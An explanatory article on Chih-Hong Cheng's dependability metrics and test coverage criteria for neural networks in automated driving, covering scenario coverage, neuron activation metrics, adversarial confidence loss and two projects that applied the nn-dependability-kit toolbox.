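# Chih-Hong Cheng's dependability metrics and test coverage for neural networks

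## What Cheng set out to measure, and his eight metrics

In 2018 the computer scientist Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts, proposed eight metrics for judging neural networks in safety-critical uses, above all automated driving. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Some of the metrics describe the network itself, such as how far its confidence falls when an engineer adds noise to a picture. Others describe the data used to develop it. The central metric, scenario coverage, is the share of all pairs of operating conditions (such as rain and a curvy road) that a data set contains.

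According to the University of Oldenburg's page *Chih-Hong Cheng*, Cheng received a doctorate from the Technical University of Munich in 2012 and then worked mainly in government and industrial research, at fortiss, Fraunhofer IKS, ABB and DENSO. He joined Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in 2024 and is now a professor at the University of Oldenburg, with a part-time post at Chalmers.

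### Safety evidence without written logic

A car maker has to show that each safety-relevant component meets its safety goals, including components that learn from data. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through a typical case, a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. He starts from the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and derives the requirement that, when a stop sign is within 80 metres on the planned path, the network must detect it in the correct location in 95% of frames. A separate requirement limits false detections, because stopping for no reason raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

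Regulators expect evidence for claims of this kind. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They do this with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The specification that Hawkins applies, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), lists properties of AI systems that can support such an argument.

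For ordinary software, part of the evidence comes from tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network has no such lines, because it consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a factor set in training, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Many networks first apply a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if it is zero. In an image network, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces confidences, such as 0.91 for "car". An engineer can't find a rule such as "if the sign is red and has eight sides, stop" by reading the numbers in between.

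Testing supplies the rest of the evidence for ordinary software, and engineers judge its thoroughness by coverage. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, define coverage as the extent to which a verification activity has satisfied its objectives, usually expressed as a percentage. Statement coverage, the weakest common version, reaches 100% once the tests have run every statement in the program. In the tutorial's two-line example program, a single test runs every statement but would still miss an "or" typed in place of an "and".

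The most safety-critical aviation software must meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each true-or-false term in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A or B", three tests are enough: A alone true, B alone true, and both false. Comparing the first test with the last isolates the effect of A, and comparing the second with the last isolates the effect of B. A decision with n terms generally needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination.

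MC/DC does not carry over well to neural networks. Each ReLU neuron acts as an if-then-else statement, so the number of possible branchings grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) called MC/DC intractable for such networks.

In 2017 they suggested relying more on mathematical proof. They took a network that suggests lane changes on a highway from 84 input variables, and tried to prove that it never suggests a large sideways speed to the left when another vehicle is there. They trained several networks on the same data, and only some satisfied the property. The computation took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network and about 3.7 hours for one of the larger ones. For the largest, the solver ran out of time before it found the maximum sideways speed, but it could prove in about three hours that the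 speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. These networks were far smaller than the image networks in a car, which may have millions of neurons.

The following year Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, concluded that testing remained the most plausible route to certification, since proof scaled poorly and there was often no specification to prove. They built on the established software-testing idea of equivalence classes. *Functional Criteria*, a textbook chapter, describes each class as a set of inputs where a program either succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them, so one test can represent the whole set. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 highly recommends that engineers analyse equivalence classes when they derive test cases. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka obtained their classes by dividing the driving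 environment by weather, landscape and similar features.

### Four attributes and eight metrics

Their paper gives the mathematics of scenario coverage. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, a 2018 companion paper, presents all eight metrics. Cheng and Nührenberg wrote it with Chung-Hao Huang, Harald Ruess and Hirotoshi Yasuoka, and it was presented that October at MEMOCODE, a formal methods conference, in Beijing. The paper is four pages long, so some of its definitions are brief.

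The MEMOCODE paper splits dependability into four attributes, with the initials RICC:

- **Robustness**: the network withstands distortions of its input, including distortions that an attacker has designed.
- **Interpretability**: engineers can understand important aspects of what the network has learned.
- **Completeness**: the training data cover all important scenarios, as far as possible. A scenario is one value chosen for every operating condition, such as sunny weather, a stone surface and a straight road.
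- **Correctness**: the network performs its perception task without errors.

Unlike the others, completeness is a property of the data, and it is hard to reach by brute force. Hawkins's sign detector has six environmental features, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations before the engineer removes any that cannot occur.

The table shows which attributes Cheng and colleagues assigned to each metric. They supported these assignments with short arguments rather than experiments.

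| Metric | Attributes | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Completeness, correctness | A data set with a label for every operating condition |
| Neuron k-activation | Completeness, correctness | Inputs, one layer of the network and a number k; no labels |
| Neuron activation pattern | Robustness, interpretability, completeness | Inputs from a single scenario, one layer and a number of groups |
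| Adversarial confidence loss | Robustness, correctness | Test inputs with their correct classes, a list of perturbations and a limit on their strength |
| Scenario-based performance degradation | Completeness, correctness | A performance measure and scenario labels |
| Interpretation precision | Interpretability, correctness | Images with class labels and the exact outline of each object |
| Occlusion sensitivity covering | Robustness, interpretability | The same outlined images |
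| Weighted accuracy/confusion | Correctness | Class labels and a penalty for each kind of error |

The labels that some metrics need are a practical constraint. Two metrics need images in which each object's pixels are marked, as in the public VOC2012 dataset, and scenario coverage needs a record of the weather, road and other conditions for every image. The two neuron metrics, which concern the on/off states of neurons in one layer, need no labels for individual objects.

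### The five metrics outside coverage and activation

**Adversarial confidence loss** is a measure of how much confidence the network loses under the worst of several known disturbances. The engineer draws up a list of perturbations T₁ to Tₙ, which may range from a simple rotation to an attack such as FGSM (the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error). A parameter ε limits their strength. For each test image the engineer applies every perturbation, records the change in the network's output and keeps the most negative change. The metric is the average of these worst cases over the test set In:

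M_adv = (1/|In|) · Σ min_i [ NN(T_i(in, ε)) − NN(in) ]

In the MEMOCODE paper's example, the network assigns a probability of 0.91 to "car" for a picture of a vehicle. Of three perturbations, FGSM lowers that probability the most, to 0.69, so this image contributes −0.22 to the metric, where a value near zero is good.

Adding a perturbation to the list can only worsen the metric or leave it unchanged, so two networks are comparable only under the same list and the same ε. The average can also hide a rare collapse. If 99 images lose nothing and one loses 0.9, the metric is −0.009, which looks excellent. To improve the value, Cheng and colleagues suggest adding perturbed images to the training set or using training methods with provable bounds.

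**Interpretation precision** addresses a different worry, that a network may recognise an object by its surroundings. If every bicycle in the training data stands on a cycle path, the network may in effect have learned to detect cycle paths. The engineer covers one small part of the image at a time, runs the network on each altered image and notes the probability that it still gives to the original class. The results form a heatmap with one value for each position of the cover. Positions where the probability falls below a chosen threshold ρ are "hot", meaning that the network depends on what lies there. The metric is the share of hot pixels at which the cover overlaps the object:

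M_interpret = |hot ∩ object| / |hot|

The paper illustrates this with a schematic pedestrian. Five of the heatmap's nine hot pixels overlap the body, which gives 5/9, or about 0.56, so nearly half of what the network depends on is background. The authors also ran the computation on a real street scene with a person standing in front of a red car. The network identified the car mostly from the correct areas, but for the person, many of the hot pixels were elsewhere. As a remedy, they propose collecting images of the same kind of object in other surroundings.

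**Occlusion sensitivity covering** uses the same heatmap with another denominator. It is the share of the object that is hot:

M_OccSen = |hot ∩ object| / |object|

The schematic pedestrian takes up 30 pixels, of which five are hot, all at the head, so the value is 5/30, or about 0.17. A lower value is better here, because a high one means that a small obstruction in many different places could make the network miss the object. The location of the hot pixels also matters. If a network depends on the heads of dogs, the engineer should test it on a dog whose head is behind a signpost and, if the network fails, add more images of partly hidden objects to the training set.

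It makes sense to read interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity together. If no small obstruction disturbs a network, it has no hot pixels. Its occlusion sensitivity is then zero, the best possible score, but its interpretation precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Both metrics also depend on the threshold ρ, so their values are hard to interpret without it. Raising ρ makes more pixels hot, so occlusion sensitivity can only rise or stay the same, while interpretation precision may move either way.

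**Weighted accuracy/confusion** weights errors by how dangerous they are. Plain accuracy counts mistaking a pedestrian for background the same as mistaking background for a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues grade the errors with plus signs. Mistaking a pedestrian for background gets four, the highest penalty, because pedestrians have no protection. Mistaking a vehicle for background gets three, and mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle gets two. Mistaking a vehicle for a pedestrian, or background for either, gets one.

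The plus signs are qualitative, so the engineer has to turn them into numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine which network ranks higher. Suppose one network misses a single pedestrian and another reports three pedestrians who are not there. If each plus sign counts as one penalty point, the first network gets four points and the second gets three, so the second is better. If a missed pedestrian counts only twice as much as a falsely reported one, the first is better. The paper recommends training on more examples and building the same penalties into the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

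The paper describes **scenario-based performance degradation** in a single sentence, without details. It allows two procedures. The first is to report an ordinary performance measure, such as accuracy or the mean time between failures, separately for each scenario. In an invented example, a network that is right on 98% of 900 sunny images and 60% of 100 rainy ones has an overall accuracy of 94.2%, which hides its poor performance in rain. The second is to reduce the overall figure to account for scenarios missing from the data, using scenario coverage as the discount factor. If the discount is a plain multiplication, 95% accuracy on a data set with a scenario coverage of 0.8 becomes 76%. This lower figure is a penalty for missing evidence, not an estimate of accuracy on the road, because the network's performance in the missing scenarios is unknown.

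### From definitions to a toolbox

The MEMOCODE paper defines the metrics and illustrates some of them on small examples. It does not test whether networks with better metric values fail less often. In its outlook, it describes a "complete and validated set" of metrics as the ultimate goal and mentions a testing tool for evaluating the metrics' usefulness in industrial projects.

Later that year, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) presented *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox that includes some of the metrics. Its repository has code for computing metrics and generating test cases that raise them, and worked examples on public image collections. The toolbox also contains a program for proving properties of a network and a monitor for use in operation, which compares the on/off pattern of neurons for each new input with the patterns from training and warns when it finds no match.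 The authors linked these functions to the goals of a safety argument.

In one of their examples, a network selects the vehicle that an adaptive cruise control should follow, from a list with a fixed number of slots. If there are fewer vehicles than slots, the network must not select an empty slot, and the toolbox can prove within seconds that it doesn't.

Their other example applies adversarial confidence loss, which the toolbox calls perturbation loss, to a network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The toolbox altered a picture of an end-of-no-overtaking sign in seven ways. On the original picture, the network gave the right answer with 100% confidence. When the toolbox added Gaussian noise, a random disturbance of the pixel values, the network's confidence was 16.6% and it chose a different sign. Across the complete data set, however, the authors singled out snow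 and FGSM attacks as the weaknesses, while the network lost almost no confidence under haze and fog. For each perturbation, the toolbox reports the maximum drop as well as the average, which shows some of what an average alone would hide.

The kit has since been used outside driving. fortiss' *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks* lists medical image classification and space navigation among the kit's applications. Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) wrote a guideline for using it. The guideline includes two image-classification projects in which the kit's results informed the development of the network.

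## Measuring and raising a data set's scenario coverage

Scenario coverage comes from combinatorial testing, a method for programs with too many settings to try every combination. The tester instead makes sure that every pair of settings, or every triple, occurs in at least one test. Cheng and colleagues presented their version for driving data in October 2018 at ATVA, a conference on automated verification in Los Angeles. It treats operating conditions as the settings and images as the tests.

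### Conditions, labels and constraints

The engineer starts with a list of conditions, each with a finite list of values. A natural source is the vehicle's operational design domain, the circumstances in which its maker intends it to drive. Cheng and colleagues' MEMOCODE paper uses three conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and road shape (straight or curvy). These give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios and 21 pairs of values (nine of weather and surface, six of weather and shape, and six of surface and shape). Each pair is a cell that the data set may or may not contain.

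Adding a condition multiplies the number of scenarios but only adds to the number of pairs. If the engineer includes the time of day (day or night), the scenarios double from 18 to 36, while the cells for pairs increase from 21 to 37.

Adding a condition to an existing test set can require more tests than including it from the start. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of roads and lanes that the team built at the car-parts maker Bosch. The model had 15 conditions, and 420 tests covered every pair. The team then added road friction, with four values. A test set designed from scratch would still have needed only 420 tests, but all the existing tests assumed normal friction, so the team needed 63 more.

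The next step, labelling the images, can be expensive because ordinary object labels do not record the weather or road surface. Both projects in the guideline by Sahu and colleagues left out scenario coverage. The medical project had retina images with few labels. The other involved detecting pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels, where conditions vary so little that the developers could control coverage by hand.

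Constraints then remove impossible combinations, which would otherwise keep the data set's coverage below 100%. If the list includes the time of day, the engineer might rule out sunny weather at night. This would remove one of the 37 cells and six of the 36 scenarios.

A constraint that wrongly excludes scenarios inflates a data set's coverage, because it removes missing scenarios from the total without adding data. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the data set contains three of 27 scenarios. A constraint that excludes six of the missing ones raises coverage from 3/27 (11%) to 3/21 (14%). If those six scenarios do occur on the road, the correct figure is still 11%.

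### Weights and the choice of k

By default, one data point fills a cell. An engineer who wants more data on dangerous situations can assign weights to values, and each cell then needs as many data points as the product of its weights. If rain has a weight of 3 and every other value has a weight of 1, each cell with rain needs three data points. Filling the cells in the three-condition example then takes 31 data points instead of 21.

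Multiplying the weights makes the required number of images grow quickly when a cell combines two important values. A cell with two weights of 3 needs nine images. Cheng and colleagues also allow the engineer to add the weights, which would require six images, or to use the larger one, which would require three. They leave the weights to domain experts or authorities and offer no rule for setting them.

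The number k is how many conditions the engineer combines at once. With k = 1, the metric only checks whether each value occurs often enough, and with k equal to the number of conditions, it checks every full scenario. Scenario coverage normally uses k = 2. The case for a small k comes from ordinary software. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that most errors there result from interactions among a few parameter values.

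Gladisch and colleagues measured how much more testing a larger k requires. Their model of a person crossing the road in front of a car had ten conditions and, after constraints, allowed 9,216 scenarios. They generated test sets with PICT, an open-source program.

| k | Cells to fill | Tests that PICT generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
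| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

The number of cells falls at the end because there are 120 ways to choose seven conditions out of ten but only 45 ways to choose eight. The number of tests keeps rising, and each test requires finding or generating at least one image.

### Filling the tables

With these choices made, the engineer draws up one table for each pair of conditions and goes through the data set, marking the cells that each image fills. Suppose that it contains two images, (sunny, stone, straight) and (rainy, tarmac, curvy). Each fills one cell in each of the three tables, so together they fill 6 of 21, or 29%. (At one point the MEMOCODE paper prints the denominator as 2 + 6 + 6, but it should be 9 + 6 + 6.)

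A third image, (cloudy, mud, curvy), fills three more cells and raises coverage to 9 of 21, or 43%. The table below combines the three pairings. Each filled cell shows the number of the image that fills it, and a dash marks an empty cell.

| | Stone | Mud | Tarmac | Straight | Curvy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunny** | 1 | – | – | 1 | – |
| **Cloudy** | – | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| **Rainy** | – | – | 2 | – | 2 |
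| **Straight** | 1 | – | – | | |
| **Curvy** | – | 3 | 2 | | |

No other choice could have added more than three cells, and some would have added fewer. For example, (sunny, stone, curvy) would have added only two, because the first image already combines sun with stone. Full coverage takes at least nine images, one for each combination of weather and surface. Nine are enough if the engineer varies the road shape among them, so half of the 18 scenarios can fill every cell.

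A data set can fill more than half of the pairs while showing hardly any of the full scenarios. In the ten-condition model by Gladisch and colleagues, eight existing test cases covered about 0.2% of the 9,216 possible scenarios but filled 175 of the 321 pairs, or 55%. PICT then needed 15 more tests to fill the rest. Both percentages describe the same evidence, and the second is higher because filling every pair is a much weaker requirement than showing every scenario.

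### The general formula

With weights, the definition of k-projection coverage is:

coverage = Σ min(data points in the cell, data points required) / Σ data points required

Both sums run over every possible cell for every choice of k conditions. The minimum in the numerator prevents surplus data in one cell from making up for a gap in another, so extra images of sunny motorways don't raise coverage once their cells are full.

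Cheng and colleagues illustrate the formula with six data points and three conditions, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. Three of the points are at (2, 0, 2), two are at (1, 1, 1) and one is at (0, 2, 0). Every value has a weight of 2.

For k = 1 there are nine cells, one for each value of each condition. Each cell needs two data points, which makes 18 in total. For the first condition, the value 2 occurs three times, but only two of these count. The value 1 occurs twice and the value 0 once, so the condition contributes five. The other two conditions also contribute five each, so coverage is 15/18, or 83%.

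For k = 2 there are three tables of nine cells, and each cell needs 2 × 2 = 4 data points, for a total of 108. No cell has more than four points, so all six points count in each table, and coverage is 18/108, or 17%. The same calculation for k = 3 gives 6/216, or 3%. Because the same data can give such different results, a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the engineer also reports k and the weights.

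Another example measures coverage of full scenarios using the same six points. The value 2 has a weight of 3 in the first and third conditions, and all other weights are 1. Full coverage then requires 75 data points, of which the data set supplies five, so coverage is 1/15. The preprint gives 1/13, an arithmetic error.

If every weight is 1, the formula matches an existing measure from software testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, 2013) defines "total variable-value configuration coverage" as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in at least one test. In the paper's example, four tests of a program with four on/off settings cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. The paper also defines a stricter measure, the share of pairs of settings for which all four combinations of values occur, and the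 same tests score 33% on it.

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to assess tests that engineers had written for other purposes, such as a suite of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software. A collection of driving images is similar, because whoever recorded it was probably not trying to cover pairs.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the connection to combinatorial testing, but they understate the earlier work when they argue that the field grew out of hardware testing and so had no need for quantities or constraints. Kuhn and colleagues had already counted only the combinations that constraints allow, and the reference work *Combinatorial Testing* defines test sets in which every combination must occur at least a given number of times. The weights go further by letting the required number differ from cell to cell.

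### How many data points full coverage takes

Each data point belongs to exactly one scenario, so without projection, full coverage needs at least one data point per scenario. With 20 conditions of three values each, that is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. For k = 2 there are 190 pairs of conditions with nine cells each, or 1,710 cells in total. For k = 3 there are 1,140 triples with 27 cells each, or 30,780. (The preprint prints 10,260, which counts only nine cells per triple.)

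In general, n conditions with v values each have vⁿ scenarios, which is exponential in n. The number of cells is C(n, k) · vᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n conditions. For a fixed k, this is polynomial in n. Doubling the number of conditions squares the number of scenarios but only roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If the largest weight is β, a cell needs at most βᵏ data points, so the total number of data points required is still polynomial in n.

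These figures are upper limits, reached only if each data point fills a single cell, but an image with 20 labels fills 190 pairs at once. Mathematicians call a table of tests that covers everything a covering array, and they have long studied how few tests it needs. Lawrence and colleagues report that for a fixed k, the minimum number of tests grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of conditions.

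The smallest number of tests that covers every pair of n two-valued conditions is the lowest N for which C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) is at least n, where ⌈N/2⌉ means N/2 rounded up. With 40 conditions, N = 8 gives 35, which is too low, and N = 9 gives 56. Nine well-chosen tests out of more than a trillion possible scenarios can therefore fill all 3,120 cells. This assumes that every weight is 1 and that the tester can freely combine all the values.

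### How hard the calculations are

Cheng and colleagues also asked how much computing time the metric needs. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given a solution. One of the hardest problems in NP is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting how many choices make the formula true.

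Computing the exact coverage of all scenarios is #P-hard if there are constraints, because finding the denominator requires counting the scenarios that the constraints allow. If every condition has two values, a scenario is an assignment of true or false to each condition and the constraints form a logical formula, so counting the allowed scenarios means counting the formula's solutions.

Projection makes this easier. Without constraints, the program only has to go through a polynomial number of cells and count the data points in each, so the calculation is in P. With constraints, it also has to check whether each cell is possible, which may not be obvious. Suppose one constraint allows icy roads only in winter and another rules out leaves on the trees in winter. Icy roads and leafy trees then form an impossible pair, although neither constraint mentions both. Each check is a SAT problem,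 so Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculation is in NP. But NP contains only yes-or-no problems, and the calculation must also establish which cells are impossible. A more exact description would be polynomial time with the help of a SAT solver.

Finding the fewest extra scenarios for full coverage is easy when k = 1 and there are no constraints. For each condition, the algorithm gives a new scenario a value that still needs data, or an arbitrary value if none does. It adds scenarios this way until every value has enough data. The number of new scenarios equals the largest number of data points missing from any single condition. In the six-point example, each condition lacks one data point, and a second point at (0, 2, 0) supplies all three.

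For k = 3, Cheng and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether one new data point can raise coverage by a given amount, even without constraints. They do this by showing that anyone who could answer the question quickly could also solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which a formula consists of clauses with three terms each, such as "x or not-y or z". The proof works as follows:

1. Turn each of the formula's n variables into a condition with the values 0 (false), 1 (true) and 2 (a filler). The filler has a weight of 0, so cells that contain it do not count.
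2. For each clause, add a data point with the three values that make the clause false. For the clause above, these are x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. All other conditions get the filler, so the data point fills exactly one cell that counts.
3. Ask whether a single new data point could fill C(n, 3) further cells, one for every choice of three conditions.

Such a point can't contain any fillers and must avoid every cell that is already full. Its values therefore make no clause false, so they solve the formula. Conversely, any solution to the formula gives such a point.

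This result is narrower than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction describes finding a minimum set of scenarios for full coverage as NP-complete for k = 3, but the proof concerns the gain from a single new point. The introduction also mentions that the difficulty of finding a minimum set for pairs was an open question, because the published proof was wrong.

### Choosing the next scenario

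In practice, Cheng and colleagues build up the data set one scenario at a time. They find each new scenario with a 0-1 integer program, a problem in which every variable is either 0 or 1 and a solver maximises a sum subject to linear inequalities. There is a variable x for each value of each condition, which is 1 if the new scenario has that value. Exactly one x per condition must be 1. There is also a variable y for each cell that still lacks data, which is 1 if the new scenario would fall into that cell. For the pair cloudy and mud, the two kinds of variable are connected by this inequality:

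0 ≤ x(cloudy) + x(mud) − 2 · y(cloudy, mud) ≤ 1

If the scenario has both values, the two x's add up to 2 and y must be 1. Otherwise, y must be 0. The solver then maximises the sum of the y's, which is the number of cells that would gain a data point. After the first two images in the weather, surface and shape example, 15 cells are empty and the highest possible sum is 3. One scenario that reaches this sum is (cloudy, mud, curvy).

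Constraints become additional inequalities. The program selects only the best next scenario, so repeating it does not guarantee the smallest final set. It also counts every unfilled cell equally, even if some have higher weights. Cheng and his coauthors propose to improve on both limitations.

Their 2018 prototype connected this program to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used six conditions: the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), whether the lane is straight or curvy, whether the road has one or two lanes on the car's side, which lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is oncoming traffic. These give 96 scenarios and 70 pairs. Adding the constraint that a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road leaves 72 scenarios and 69 pairs.

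The data set began with five randomly captured images. For each new scenario, the prototype set the weather and camera angle in the simulator and took a picture. It could also pass the simulator's outline of the scene to Pix2Pix, a neural network that turns such outlines into realistic images. Adding six generated images filled all 69 pairs. The resulting 11 images represent at most 11 of the 72 possible scenarios, or 15%.

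An engineer who needs real photographs has to go out and find the missing scenarios. To estimate how much a plan helps, Gladisch and colleagues drew random scenarios from their ten-condition model, imitating driving around without a plan. PICT needed 21 tests to cover all 321 pairs, whereas 21 random scenarios missed about 28 on average. Fifty random scenarios missed about three, and 100 sometimes missed one or two.

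## Measuring how much of a network the tests exercise

Scenario coverage depends only on the labels in a data set, so it is the same for every network trained on that data. To measure structural coverage, an engineer runs the network on the test inputs and records how much of its interior they exercise, much as statement coverage records which lines of a program the tests run.

### Neuron coverage and an MC/DC for networks

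The best-known structural measure is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Ordinary code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because processing a single image runs nearly all of the code. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates neuron coverage with a network of six neurons, whose outputs are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The same input activates four of the six neurons (67%) with a threshold of 0, but only one (17%) with a threshold of 0.75.

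DeepXplore alters images to activate more neurons and keeps those that cause an error in at least one of several similarly trained networks. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, its developers found that raising neuron coverage tends to make the test inputs more diverse.

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) considered neuron coverage too weak, because a few inputs from the training data can bring it to 100%. They adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to isolate the effect of each term in a decision. In their version, the terms are the neurons of one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons switch on or off between the two inputs while no other neuron in the first neuron's layer switches. The isolation is looser than in MC/DC, because those other neurons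 may still change in value. Three further criteria replace the switch with a large change in value for the first neuron, the second or both.

Sun and colleagues' best evidence comes from ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each at least 97% accurate. A solver generated inputs to satisfy the criterion and covered between 86.7% and 100% of the neuron pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, in which two nearly identical pictures receive different classifications. Sun and colleagues concluded that their criteria strike a balance, because full coverage is hard but feasible to reach and the tests find errors. However, all of these test sets were built for high coverage, and the solver looked for the smallest possible change between two inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds errors, but not that a test set with higher coverage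 finds more of them.

### Cheng's objections and his own neuron metrics

Cheng and colleagues had already discussed an early version of this work in their ATVA paper. They wrote that MC/DC itself fails to provide assurance for neural networks. It is intractable for ReLU networks because the number of branches grows exponentially. For networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, it is trivial because the computation has no branches, so a single test is enough.

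The version by Sun and colleagues avoids the exponential growth by looking at two neurons at a time, but Cheng and colleagues had a more basic objection, that no one can enforce what a neuron means. In ordinary code, a programmer decides what a term such as "speed above 50" means, so testing both outcomes tests two kinds of situation. With a neuron, engineers can only study the trained network to find out what seems to activate it. Cheng and colleagues therefore thought that criteria for a network's internal structure were less likely to bring direct benefits. They also expected adversarial examples to become less of a concern as training methods with provable bounds improved. Even so, they called the two approaches complementary.

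A few weeks later, in the MEMOCODE paper, Cheng and colleagues added that the activation of a single neuron usually has little connection with the network's final result, but they still proposed two neuron metrics. They reasoned that an active ReLU neuron has probably detected a feature, and that layers near the output capture high-level features. Combinations of active neurons in such a layer would therefore also form scenarios, independent of the conditions an engineer has listed.

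The **neuron k-activation metric** applies the method of scenario coverage to these combinations. Each neuron in the chosen layer is a condition with two values, on and off. For c neurons, the metric is:

M_neu-k-act = filled cells / (C(c, k) · 2ᵏ)

A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs. Each pair has four on/off combinations, which makes 130,560 cells. The whole layer has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, about 10⁷⁷. With k = 1, the metric is a stricter form of neuron coverage for one layer, because the tests must turn each neuron off at least once as well as on.

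In an invented layer of three neurons, there are three pairs and 12 cells. Four inputs can fill all of them, although the layer has eight possible patterns:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Cells filled so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | off | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| 2 | off | on | on | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| 3 | on | off | on | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| 4 | off | off | off | 12 of 12 (100%) |

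Any single input scores 25%, because it fills one of the four cells for every pair. Twelve suitable patterns would fill all 130,560 cells of the 256-neuron layer, according to the formula for covering pairs of two-valued conditions. But an engineer chooses images, not activation patterns, and the trained network may be unable to produce some combinations. The metric has no constraints to remove these from the total, so 100% may be impossible without anyone knowing.

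Using pairs of neurons near the output partly addresses the complaint about single neurons, but not the one about meaning. An engineer knows what to photograph to fill an empty cell for cloudy weather and mud, but not what to photograph to fill one for "neuron 17 on, neuron 203 off".

The **neuron activation pattern metric** measures how much the network's response varies within a single scenario. Cheng and colleagues expected similar inputs to activate a similar number of neurons. The engineer sorts the inputs into γ groups of equal width by how many neurons they activate. The engineer then finds the largest group and calculates the share of inputs outside that group and its immediate neighbours.

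Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and the engineer sorts 20 images of a straight tarmac road in the rain into ten groups by the number of neurons they activate. Twelve images activate 40 to 49 neurons, five activate 50 to 59, two activate 70 to 79 and one activates 10 to 19. The last three images are the outliers, so the metric is 3/20, or 15%. A high value is a reason to investigate the outliers, but a low value is weaker evidence of a consistent response, because the metric depends only on how many neurons are active, not which ones. Two images that activate entirely different sets of 45 neurons fall into the same group.

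### Two projects that used the metrics

The guideline by Sahu and colleagues reports the results when developers applied both metrics in 2019 and 2020. The medical project trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in pictures of the retina. The team analysed a layer of 512 neurons, which has 523,264 cells for pairs of neurons, at several stages of training. The table gives the results for diseased eyes, recalculated from the published cell counts because some of the printed decimals are wrong. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

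| Epoch | Pair coverage | Neurons that were both on and off at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 113 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 344 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 275 |
| 60 | 0.49 | 223 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 95 |
| 110 | 0.34 | 88 |

The last column follows from the counts for k = 1, where a neuron fills two cells if it switches and one if it never does. By epoch 110, 424 of the 512 neurons were in the same state for every diseased eye.

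Sahu and colleagues attributed the rise to the network learning features of the retina, and the fall to the network unlearning features from its earlier training on everyday photographs. They took the low final value as a sign that the network could do without many of its neurons. The developers pruned it by repeatedly removing the channels (groups of neurons) whose outputs were most often zero. With 74% pruned, overall accuracy was 76.9%, down from 77.0%, and predictions took less than half as long. But accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%. This loss had little effect on overall accuracy because the data set had far more healthy eyes.

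The team also plotted how many neurons each image activated, the count on which the activation pattern metric is based. During training, this number fell for healthy eyes and rose for diseased ones. The developers found this reassuring because a network should need to detect features to recognise a disease, but not to recognise its absence.

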